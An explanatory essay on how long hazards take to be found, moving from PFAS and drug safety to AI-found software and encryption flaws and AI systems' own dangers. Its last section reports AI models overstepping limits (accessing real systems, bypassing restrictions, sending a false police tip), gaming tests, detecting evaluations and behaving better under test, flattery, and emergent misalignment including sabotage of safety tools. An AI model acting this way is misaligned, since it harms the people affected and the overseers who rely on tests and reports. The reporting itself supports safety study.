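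The first outside clue came in 1968, when the toxicologist Donald Taves reported that human blood contained fluorine in a form other than ordinary fluoride. By 1976 Taves, Warren Guy and Wallace Brey had found it in samples from blood banks in Texas and New York, and they suspected that it came from commercial products. They could tell that the compound resembled PFOA, but their method couldn't firmly identify it.

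Guy had asked 3M in 1975 whether its products might be the source. Company records disclosed in later lawsuits show that 3M's staff pleaded ignorance and its chemists then matched the substance to PFOS. The manufacturers also had evidence of toxicity. DuPont's toxicologists had seen enlarged livers in rats by 1961. 3M had to stop a 1978 study of PFOS in monkeys after about three weeks because the animals were dying. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia factory and did not warn the people drinking it.

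Most outsiders learned how far PFAS had spread only after 1998, when 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it had found PFOS in the blood of the general population. In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. Around the same time, the lawyer Robert Bilott, who represented a farmer whose cattle were dying near the DuPont factory, obtained many of DuPont's internal documents. A settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 local people. By 2012, the study's scientists had reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

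The first clue came about 17 years after 1951, the public learned of the contamination after nearly 50 years, and good evidence of disease in people took about 60. Better instruments helped. By the late 1990s laboratories could identify individual PFAS in blood at a few parts per billion, which Taves could not do. But the makers knew enough by the late 1970s to justify a large study of exposed people, and independent scientists could have started one then if they had seen the same results. Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff analysed the industry's documents in 2023 and concluded that it knew of the toxicity about forty years before the public health community did.

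By the early 2000s, surveys found PFAS in the blood of more than 98 percent of Americans. Average levels of PFOS have since fallen by over 85 percent, so ending production worked. An international treaty restricted PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS at once. In 2024 the EPA limited PFOS and PFOA to 4 parts per trillion each in drinking water. In 2025 it announced plans to give water companies until 2031 to comply and to drop its limits on four other PFAS.

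A proposal that broad responds to substitution, in which a company replaces a restricted chemical with a less-studied close relative. DuPont introduced GenX, a replacement for PFOA, in about 2009. EPA chemists found it and related compounds in North Carolina's Cape Fear River using an instrument that records the mass of every molecule it can detect, so they didn't have to know in advance what to look for. They published the discovery in 2015. Six years is quick, but the factory upstream had been releasing the same compound as a by-product since about 1980.

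Producers can also shift a chemical from one hazardous product to a quite different one. Persson and colleagues note that 77 percent of the bromine used in the United States in the 1960s went into making leaded petrol. As that market disappeared, producers increasingly used bromine to make flame retardants, several of which governments have since banned as hazardous.

### Medicines and the rule of three

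Companies must test medicines before they sell them, and regulators keep watching afterwards. The United States introduced safety reviews in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed about 100 people. Congress made the rules much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The 1976 US law on industrial chemicals let about 62,000 substances already on the market remain on sale without new tests.

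Even so, trials miss a lot. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to the study's abstract, which katheride, in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reproduces for a medical library, 71 of the drugs (32 percent) had at least one later safety event. There were 123 events in all:

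| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market over safety | 3 |
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 61 |
| Public safety communication | 59 |

The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which reach patients on early evidence, and nearly four times as frequent for psychiatric drugs.

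The FDA withdrew very few of these drugs, and a warning may concern a rare side effect, so these figures don't mean that a third of new drugs are too dangerous to use. A high rate of safety events may also reflect careful monitoring. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a higher rate, 69 percent after a median of 2.2 years, for 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. But that rate also includes ordinary additions to label warnings, so it doesn't show that new drugs have become more hazardous.

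Simple arithmetic explains much of what trials miss. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that a trial of *n* people sees no case is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the largest risk that could plausibly escape notice, set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small risks the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so:

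*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If nobody in a trial of 1,000 people suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. If 5 million people then take the drug, up to 15,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that strikes 1 person in 10,000, and a single case could easily be mistaken for coincidence.

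Extra cases of a common illness are even harder to spot, as they were with smoking and heart disease. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

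Still, a typical lag of about four years is far shorter than the decades it took with PFAS or lead. Toxicologists could have used many of the same methods on industrial chemicals, so better science can't explain the difference. Drug companies must produce evidence before they can sell a drug, as Joseph Aub wanted for leaded petrol in 1925. Doctors also know who takes a drug and at what dose, whereas hardly anyone knows how much PFOA they have swallowed. But a study that follows drugs for about twelve years can't record a thirty-year lag, so the comparison makes drug regulation look somewhat better than it is.

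### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known collection of slow discoveries is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards. Its editors asked specialists when the first credible warning came, what governments did about it and what that cost. For asbestos, PCBs (oily liquids once common in electrical equipment) and benzene (a solvent and a component of petrol), the main dates are these:

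| | First warning | First effective action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reports harm from the dust | 1998: Britain decides to ban white asbestos | 100 |
| PCBs | 1937: studies link the chemicals to skin disease in workers and liver damage in rats | 1972: Sweden bans uses that let them escape | 35 |
| Benzene | 1897: doctors describe bone-marrow failure in Swedish tyre workers | 1987: the United States cuts the workplace limit to 1 part per million | 90 |

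The last column depends on which measures count as effective. Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931, though The Independent describes those rules as insufficient and unenforced, and banned the more dangerous blue and brown kinds of asbestos in the mid-1980s. The long gaps are mainly delays in responding to warnings. The first warning about asbestos came within 20 years of its manufacture taking off in Britain in 1879.

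But discovering a hazard may take several steps. The inspector in 1898 knew that asbestos dust injured people's lungs. In 1955 researchers established that it caused lung cancer, and in 1960 they linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes the same "harm expansion" for tobacco, lead, PCBs and radiation. Each turned out to cause more kinds of harm, and at lower doses, than people had first thought. Even when the first warning comes quickly, the worst effect may therefore not be discovered until much later.

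These reports can't show how long a typical hazard goes unnoticed. The European Environment Agency chose its 2001 cases from "well-known hazards", and all 14 were things that authorities had once wrongly considered harmless. A dye that a company tested, found to cause cancer and abandoned would not get a chapter. Leaving out such successes makes the record look worse than it is. Hazards that nobody has discovered yet are also missing, which makes the record look better, and the reports don't show which error is larger. Many of the people who wrote the chapters had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, whose team discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

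Critics of precaution complain that governments make the opposite mistake and restrict harmless things. The first volume's editors invited industry representatives to suggest such false alarms and found none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then searched more systematically, collecting 88 alleged false alarms from published work and interviews with experts. The second volume reports that only four were genuine false alarms. Irish Environment lists them as swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight, a crop disease. In about 30 of the other cases, the risk was real. The rest were still uncertain, or critics had misdescribed the problem.

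The finding of 4 false alarms in 88 cases does not measure how often precautionary measures are mistaken. The 88 were alleged false alarms, not a random sample of regulations, and the unresolved cases could still turn out to be false alarms. False alarms can also be hard to detect, because once a government bans a substance, few people remain exposed to it and researchers have less reason to study it. The count does show that many of the critics' examples were weak.

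### Predicting toxicity from structure

Toxicologists often estimate the danger of an untested chemical from tests on similar ones. Kunnas recommended this method, called read-across, for clearing the backlog. Computers can do it on a much larger scale by comparing molecular fingerprints, rows of ones and zeros where each digit records whether a molecule contains a particular arrangement of atoms. A common measure of similarity divides the number of arrangements two molecules share by the number of distinct arrangements found in either. If one molecule has 40 arrangements, another has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 distinct arrangements between them, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

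The program learns from thousands of tested chemicals which features and which closely related chemicals are associated with toxicity. Newer systems use neural networks, which can learn useful features directly from a map of the atoms and bonds.

In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues reported that their computer program predicted nine kinds of health hazard with 80 to 95 percent accuracy, averaging its success on harmful and harmless chemicals. When laboratories repeated a standard animal test on the same chemical, the results agreed 78 to 96 percent of the time. Other chemists criticised the quality of the program's data. But in 2021 Kamel Mansouri and colleagues combined 139 models from 35 research groups and predicted how poisonous a single swallowed dose is to rats about as well as repeating the animal test would. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would begin replacing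 some animal tests of antibody drugs with methods that include computer models.

Even an accurate model raises many false alarms when most chemicals are harmless. If 5,000 of 100,000 untested chemicals are hazardous, and a model classifies 85 percent of both the hazardous and the harmless ones correctly, it flags 4,250 hazardous chemicals and misses 750. It also flags 14,250 harmless ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings are mistaken. The warnings would be a poor basis for bans, but they would still be very useful for deciding what to test first, because a flagged chemical would be about 25 times as likely to be hazardous as an unflagged one.

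The chemicals that people know least about are also the hardest to model. A program can't model the 50,000 substances whose identity companies keep secret unless those companies cooperate, and many polymers and complex mixtures have no single structure to analyze. Models do best on quick effects such as skin irritation or poisoning by one large dose, because laboratories have tested thousands of chemicals for these. There is much less data on slow damage to a child's brain. Models also predict only the kinds of harm included in their training data. Even a perfect model of toxicity in 1970 would have passed CFCs, because nobody had thought to include their effect on ozone.

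Computing has probably sped up the search for known harms in unfamiliar substances. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* describes how broad searches like the one that found GenX keep finding previously unrecognised contaminants. It is harder to show that computers have shortened the lag in tracing slow-developing diseases to their causes, because researchers still need years of data on exposed people.

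The same models can also help people design poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design software. The software normally penalised molecules that a model predicted to be toxic, and the team changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. The team did not make or test any of them.

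## Software and encryption: when the ability that finds a weakness can also exploit it

Fabio Urbina's team had to change its drug-design software to make it propose poisons. An AI model that finds weaknesses in computer programs needs no such change to help attackers, because they are looking for the same weaknesses as defenders. Software is also where AI has most clearly added to people's knowledge of hazards, which gives optimists some of their best recent evidence.

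### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner would not allow, such as hand over passwords. A *patch* is a change to the program that fixes the flaw. Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the program's makers privately and gives them time to write a patch, often 90 days, before publishing the details.

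Secrecy matters because a software flaw usually does no harm until somebody finds it, whereas CFCs destroyed ozone whether or not anyone knew. In 2014 Stéphane Chazelas discovered a flaw, later named Shellshock, that had been in a very common program for 25 years. Attackers began using it within about a day of the announcement. A long delay in finding a flaw is therefore not harmful in itself. The harm depends much more on who finds the flaw first and how quickly others can repair it.

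People also have to install a patch before it protects them, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly known about for years and used for spying until somebody stole its tool for exploiting it. Two months after the patch, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

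### Thousands of flaws in a few weeks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from the public but shared it with defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

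Anthropic attributed the success of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its skill with code. This case fits the first step of the optimists' argument much better than CFCs did, because a model that writes good code can also detect bad code. Knowing how to make a refrigerant did not help anyone understand the stratosphere.

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic also gave figures for its own search of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read:

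| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

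About 91 percent of the reported flaws that experts checked were real. Anthropic calculated that if the rates in the table held for the rest, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Warnings from models that predict toxicity can't be right as often when most chemicals are harmless, and they are much harder to check. An expert can usually run a program and see whether a flaw is there, but may have to wait years to learn whether a chemical damages children's brains.

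Repair was much slower. Only 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch. Patching 3,900 flaws at the pace of those first six weeks would take more than six years, but that estimate is too pessimistic because most maintainers still had time left in their 90 days and some issue patches without announcing them. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but if that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases.

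Large organisations can fix flaws quickly. According to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by the model in a single release of Firefox. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who were already overloaded. Anthropic concluded in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, had become the limit on security. It said in a later post that it planned to move its support towards that work.

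### How long the head start lasted

The restricted release gave defenders a head start, but less than a month later OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested GPT-5.5 on the institute's hardest set of short security problems. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives average scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

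The institute also builds simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that such gains were not limited to one family of models.

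On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release its next model, GPT-6 Astra, but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level on its own risk scale. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

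GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60 percent of those challenges. OpenAI gave its warning before releasing the model, so the company knew roughly what it was about to sell.

### Old flaws and a new hazard

The flaws that Mythos Preview found already existed, some of them in programs that specialists had examined for years. AI revealed these hazards, but it also creates a hazard by making flaws much easier to exploit.

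Suppose breaking into a small clinic's network takes experts several weeks and costs a criminal gang $50,000. The clinic could pay a ransom of at most $20,000, so the gang leaves it alone. If a model can do the same work for $200, the clinic becomes a profitable target, even though its software hasn't changed. Attackers don't need new flaws for this, because many computers still have old ones that an existing patch would fix.

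In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They said AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026), but also that it was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of the companies that signed were selling the technology that made these attacks easier. Criminals are also not the only source of danger, since a month before the letter OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

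This complicates any count of what AI has done for security. Finding and patching a flaw leaves fewer undiscovered, which is a real gain. But the patch is urgent partly because AI has made it more likely that someone will exploit the flaw.

### Repair against spread

Defenders gain from finding flaws only if they can repair them before attackers acquire the same ability. Suppose that a million computers share a flaw. Maintainers need *r* months to write a patch, and after that half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. If attackers can find and use the flaw after *t* months, and *t* is at least as long as *r*, the share of computers still exposed at that point is:

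(½)^(*t* − *r*)

If attackers need seven months and the patch takes one, about 16,000 computers are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. That number rises to 500,000 if the patch takes six months, and to the full million if it takes seven, in which case the early discovery has protected nobody. Finding more flaws can make things worse if it overloads the maintainers and delays patches.

Before AI, defenders often had some time to repair a flaw before others found it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that other people discovered and revealed only about 6 percent of them within a year. Similar AI models searching the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so delaying a repair is more dangerous than it used to be.

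Defenders have some advantages. They can find and fix some of a program's flaws before releasing it, so attackers never see them, and they can use the same models to write patches. Neither helps with an old hospital machine whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A weakness is even harder to repair when it is in the mathematics. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, published in 1977, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but would take far too long to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve methods, which protect much of the internet, use a different calculation of this kind.

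A large enough quantum computer could reverse both, so the US standards agency NIST published the first *post-quantum* standards in 2024, which use mathematics that should resist such a machine. Governments have set deadlines running to 2035 for switching to these standards (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*).

AI then began to find weaknesses in proposed replacements as well as existing methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, so the weakness was found before any production system depended on the method. Willison (2026) quotes the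 cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world was just choosing its new methods.

The next discoveries affected some encryption systems already in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies revealed that AI companies had privately told them about the weaknesses. They denied any "immediate and widespread threat", according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. But the NSA urged those who run classified and military networks to speed up the switch. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

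Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

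They had not broken the encryption itself, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither the companies nor the government named the weak methods, so outsiders had to guess, and Soghoian (2026) collected some of their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. If so, mathematicians had been studying the weak methods for about forty years or more.

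Waiting is risky even if nobody can yet use the weaknesses. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple rule for this problem with quantum computers in mind, and it works equally well for AI. If data must stay secret for *x* years, switching to safe encryption takes *y* years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, there is a problem whenever:

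*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs three years to switch to new encryption. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret for another 20 years, so the records are safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for at least 23 years. Although a patch can protect a computer that nobody has attacked yet, new encryption can't protect a message that somebody has already copied, so this harm is irreversible.

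### Whether to stop looking

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. It relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. VandeHei reports that the government asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request.

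One fear behind the reported request was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for helping to lay the foundations of modern cryptography, accepted that researchers should hold back dangerous details while others prepare defences. But she opposed slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). She argued that people trust an encryption method because experts have repeatedly tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which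 products people buy.

Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that a pause would fail because foreign companies would carry on. On his blog, he warned that secrecy may lead people who don't know what is wrong to rush the switch and disrupt important systems. He also asked whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. WannaCry makes that a reasonable question, because an agency that uses flaws for spying has a reason to leave some unrepaired.

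Goldwasser's argument is strongest for the new standards. If they have a hidden weakness, it is far better to find it before the whole world depends on them. The December warning also came out of the kind of research that a pause would stop. The case for a pause is stronger for work that turns a known weakness in an old method into a practical attack. Defenders already know they need to replace the old methods, so they would mainly learn from a working attack how urgent the replacement is. A working attack is also what a thief would most want to steal.

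## AI systems: whether their own dangers are found in time

The AI models that found weaknesses in encryption methods are much harder to inspect than the methods themselves, which are short pieces of mathematics that anyone can write down and study. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it gives good answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they then have to find out what else it does.

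The search for AI's dangers has one advantage over the earlier cases. The largest AI companies employ people to look for hazards in their own products, and governments and non-profits also test the models. In 1930, nobody at General Motors had the job of studying how CFCs affected the atmosphere.

### How people look

Much of the search for dangers happens before release. Testers question a model on subjects such as virology or hacking to see what it could help a criminal do. They also put it in invented situations and watch how it behaves. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes simulated jobs in which models altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them. Once researchers find a failure like these, they can measure how often it happens and try to prevent it.

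These situations are artificial. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on one in which Anthropic's model Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau questioned what such scenarios can prove, while the lead researcher said they still exposed serious gaps in control. Both points seem right. As with Roffo's tobacco experiments on rabbits, an artificial test can show that a model is capable of some behaviour without showing how common it will be.

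Researchers also study the numbers inside a model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that models may be easier to understand than people think. One neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, which seemed impossible to interpret, but Cammarata concluded that it was detecting a V shape found in both. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. If Hilton is even roughly right, researchers can study a model's internals to help check a particular suspicion, but can't yet use them to search generally for unknown hazards.

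The other two methods are familiar from medicine. In a controlled trial, researchers give randomly chosen volunteers access to a model and compare them with volunteers who don't have it. After releasing a model, companies review usage records and complaints, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous an AI system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the evaluation gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report with guidance from more than 100 experts, warn that reliable testing has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

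Testers can miss a model's dangers partly because they have only a few weeks with it, while its users will spend millions of hours with it and connect it to tools the testers never tried. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests, for instance by passing a programming exercise without solving the problem, and more often distinguish a test from real use.

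In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts that included both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined whether it did before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated set of tests, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers then found patterns inside the model that accompanied these remarks and suppressed those patterns. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least a little of its good conduct had depended on recognising that it was being tested.

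A chemical can't respond differently because it is being tested, as an AI system might. Toxicologists can choose the wrong animal, dose or kind of harm to study, but benzene damages bone marrow whether or not anyone is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

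Volkswagen's engineers deliberately installed software that detected emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it. Testing in real use is also more awkward for AI, because it means letting people use the model, and a dangerous one may do harm before anyone discovers the problem.

On the other hand, researchers can run experiments on a model that toxicologists can't run on a child. They can copy the model, put the copy through the same situation a thousand times, and change one sentence in the prompt to see what difference it makes. Many of a model's failures also appear immediately, in its first reply.

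### Flattery, noticed in three days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version gave excessively flattering replies, including praise for bad business ideas and congratulations to a user who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. Users immediately posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

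No hazard in the earlier cases came to light this fast. It helped that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and that anyone could see the fault by reading an answer. But according to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had no release test for flattery. The automated tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

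Yet researchers had known about the problem for more than two years when OpenAI's users found a bad case of it in April 2025. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. A known kind of test could have caught the 2025 case.

Slower harm is harder to see. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. He had died two weeks before the flattering update, so he had used a version that few people had complained about. OpenAI denied responsibility. Whatever the court decides, mental distress is so common that any extra cases caused by chatbots would be as hard to detect as smokers' extra heart attacks were.

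Researchers have also found hazards in the laboratory before anyone reported serious harm from them. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on security. Like Molina and Rowland, the researchers found the danger without looking for it, in their case while studying how well models can describe themselves.

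The finding soon proved relevant to ordinary training. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an experimental model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks used in developing Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* says the model then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked alone on longer tasks, so a company that tested only conversations would have missed it.

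Anthropic also reduced the problem by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the habit spread much less to other behaviour. The researchers had made the problem more likely by giving the model documents that described ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. The work is still good foresight, because the researchers identified a way for training to go wrong, and a way to reduce it, without waiting for it to harm anyone.

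### A false tip, noticed in seventy-two days

Incidents during AI companies' own tests came to light more slowly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

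Anthropic tested whether the false instructions were to blame by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then letting the model continue. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. No such test was possible for lead, because nobody could rerun a child's exposure with one detail changed. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, because they kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to abandon the task.

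In October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

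The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. On 18 July it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description.

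Anthropic discovered this after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police after 81 days, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They had not known about the tip until the company told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

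The evidence was presumably in Anthropic's own records from the first day, so none of those 72 days was latency. It was in a mass of automated runs that nobody had read closely enough. Anyone who used ChatGPT could easily see the effects of the flattering update, but only Anthropic could have noticed that a computer had written this tip. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

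Haiku 4.5 had also done well on earlier tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release assessment of how safely the model worked on its own. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score on a test of whether models resort to blackmail and similar behaviour. Those scores may be accurate, but they give little information about what the model does with a web form, a more routine situation that the testers had not thought to forbid.

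### A careful trial of older models

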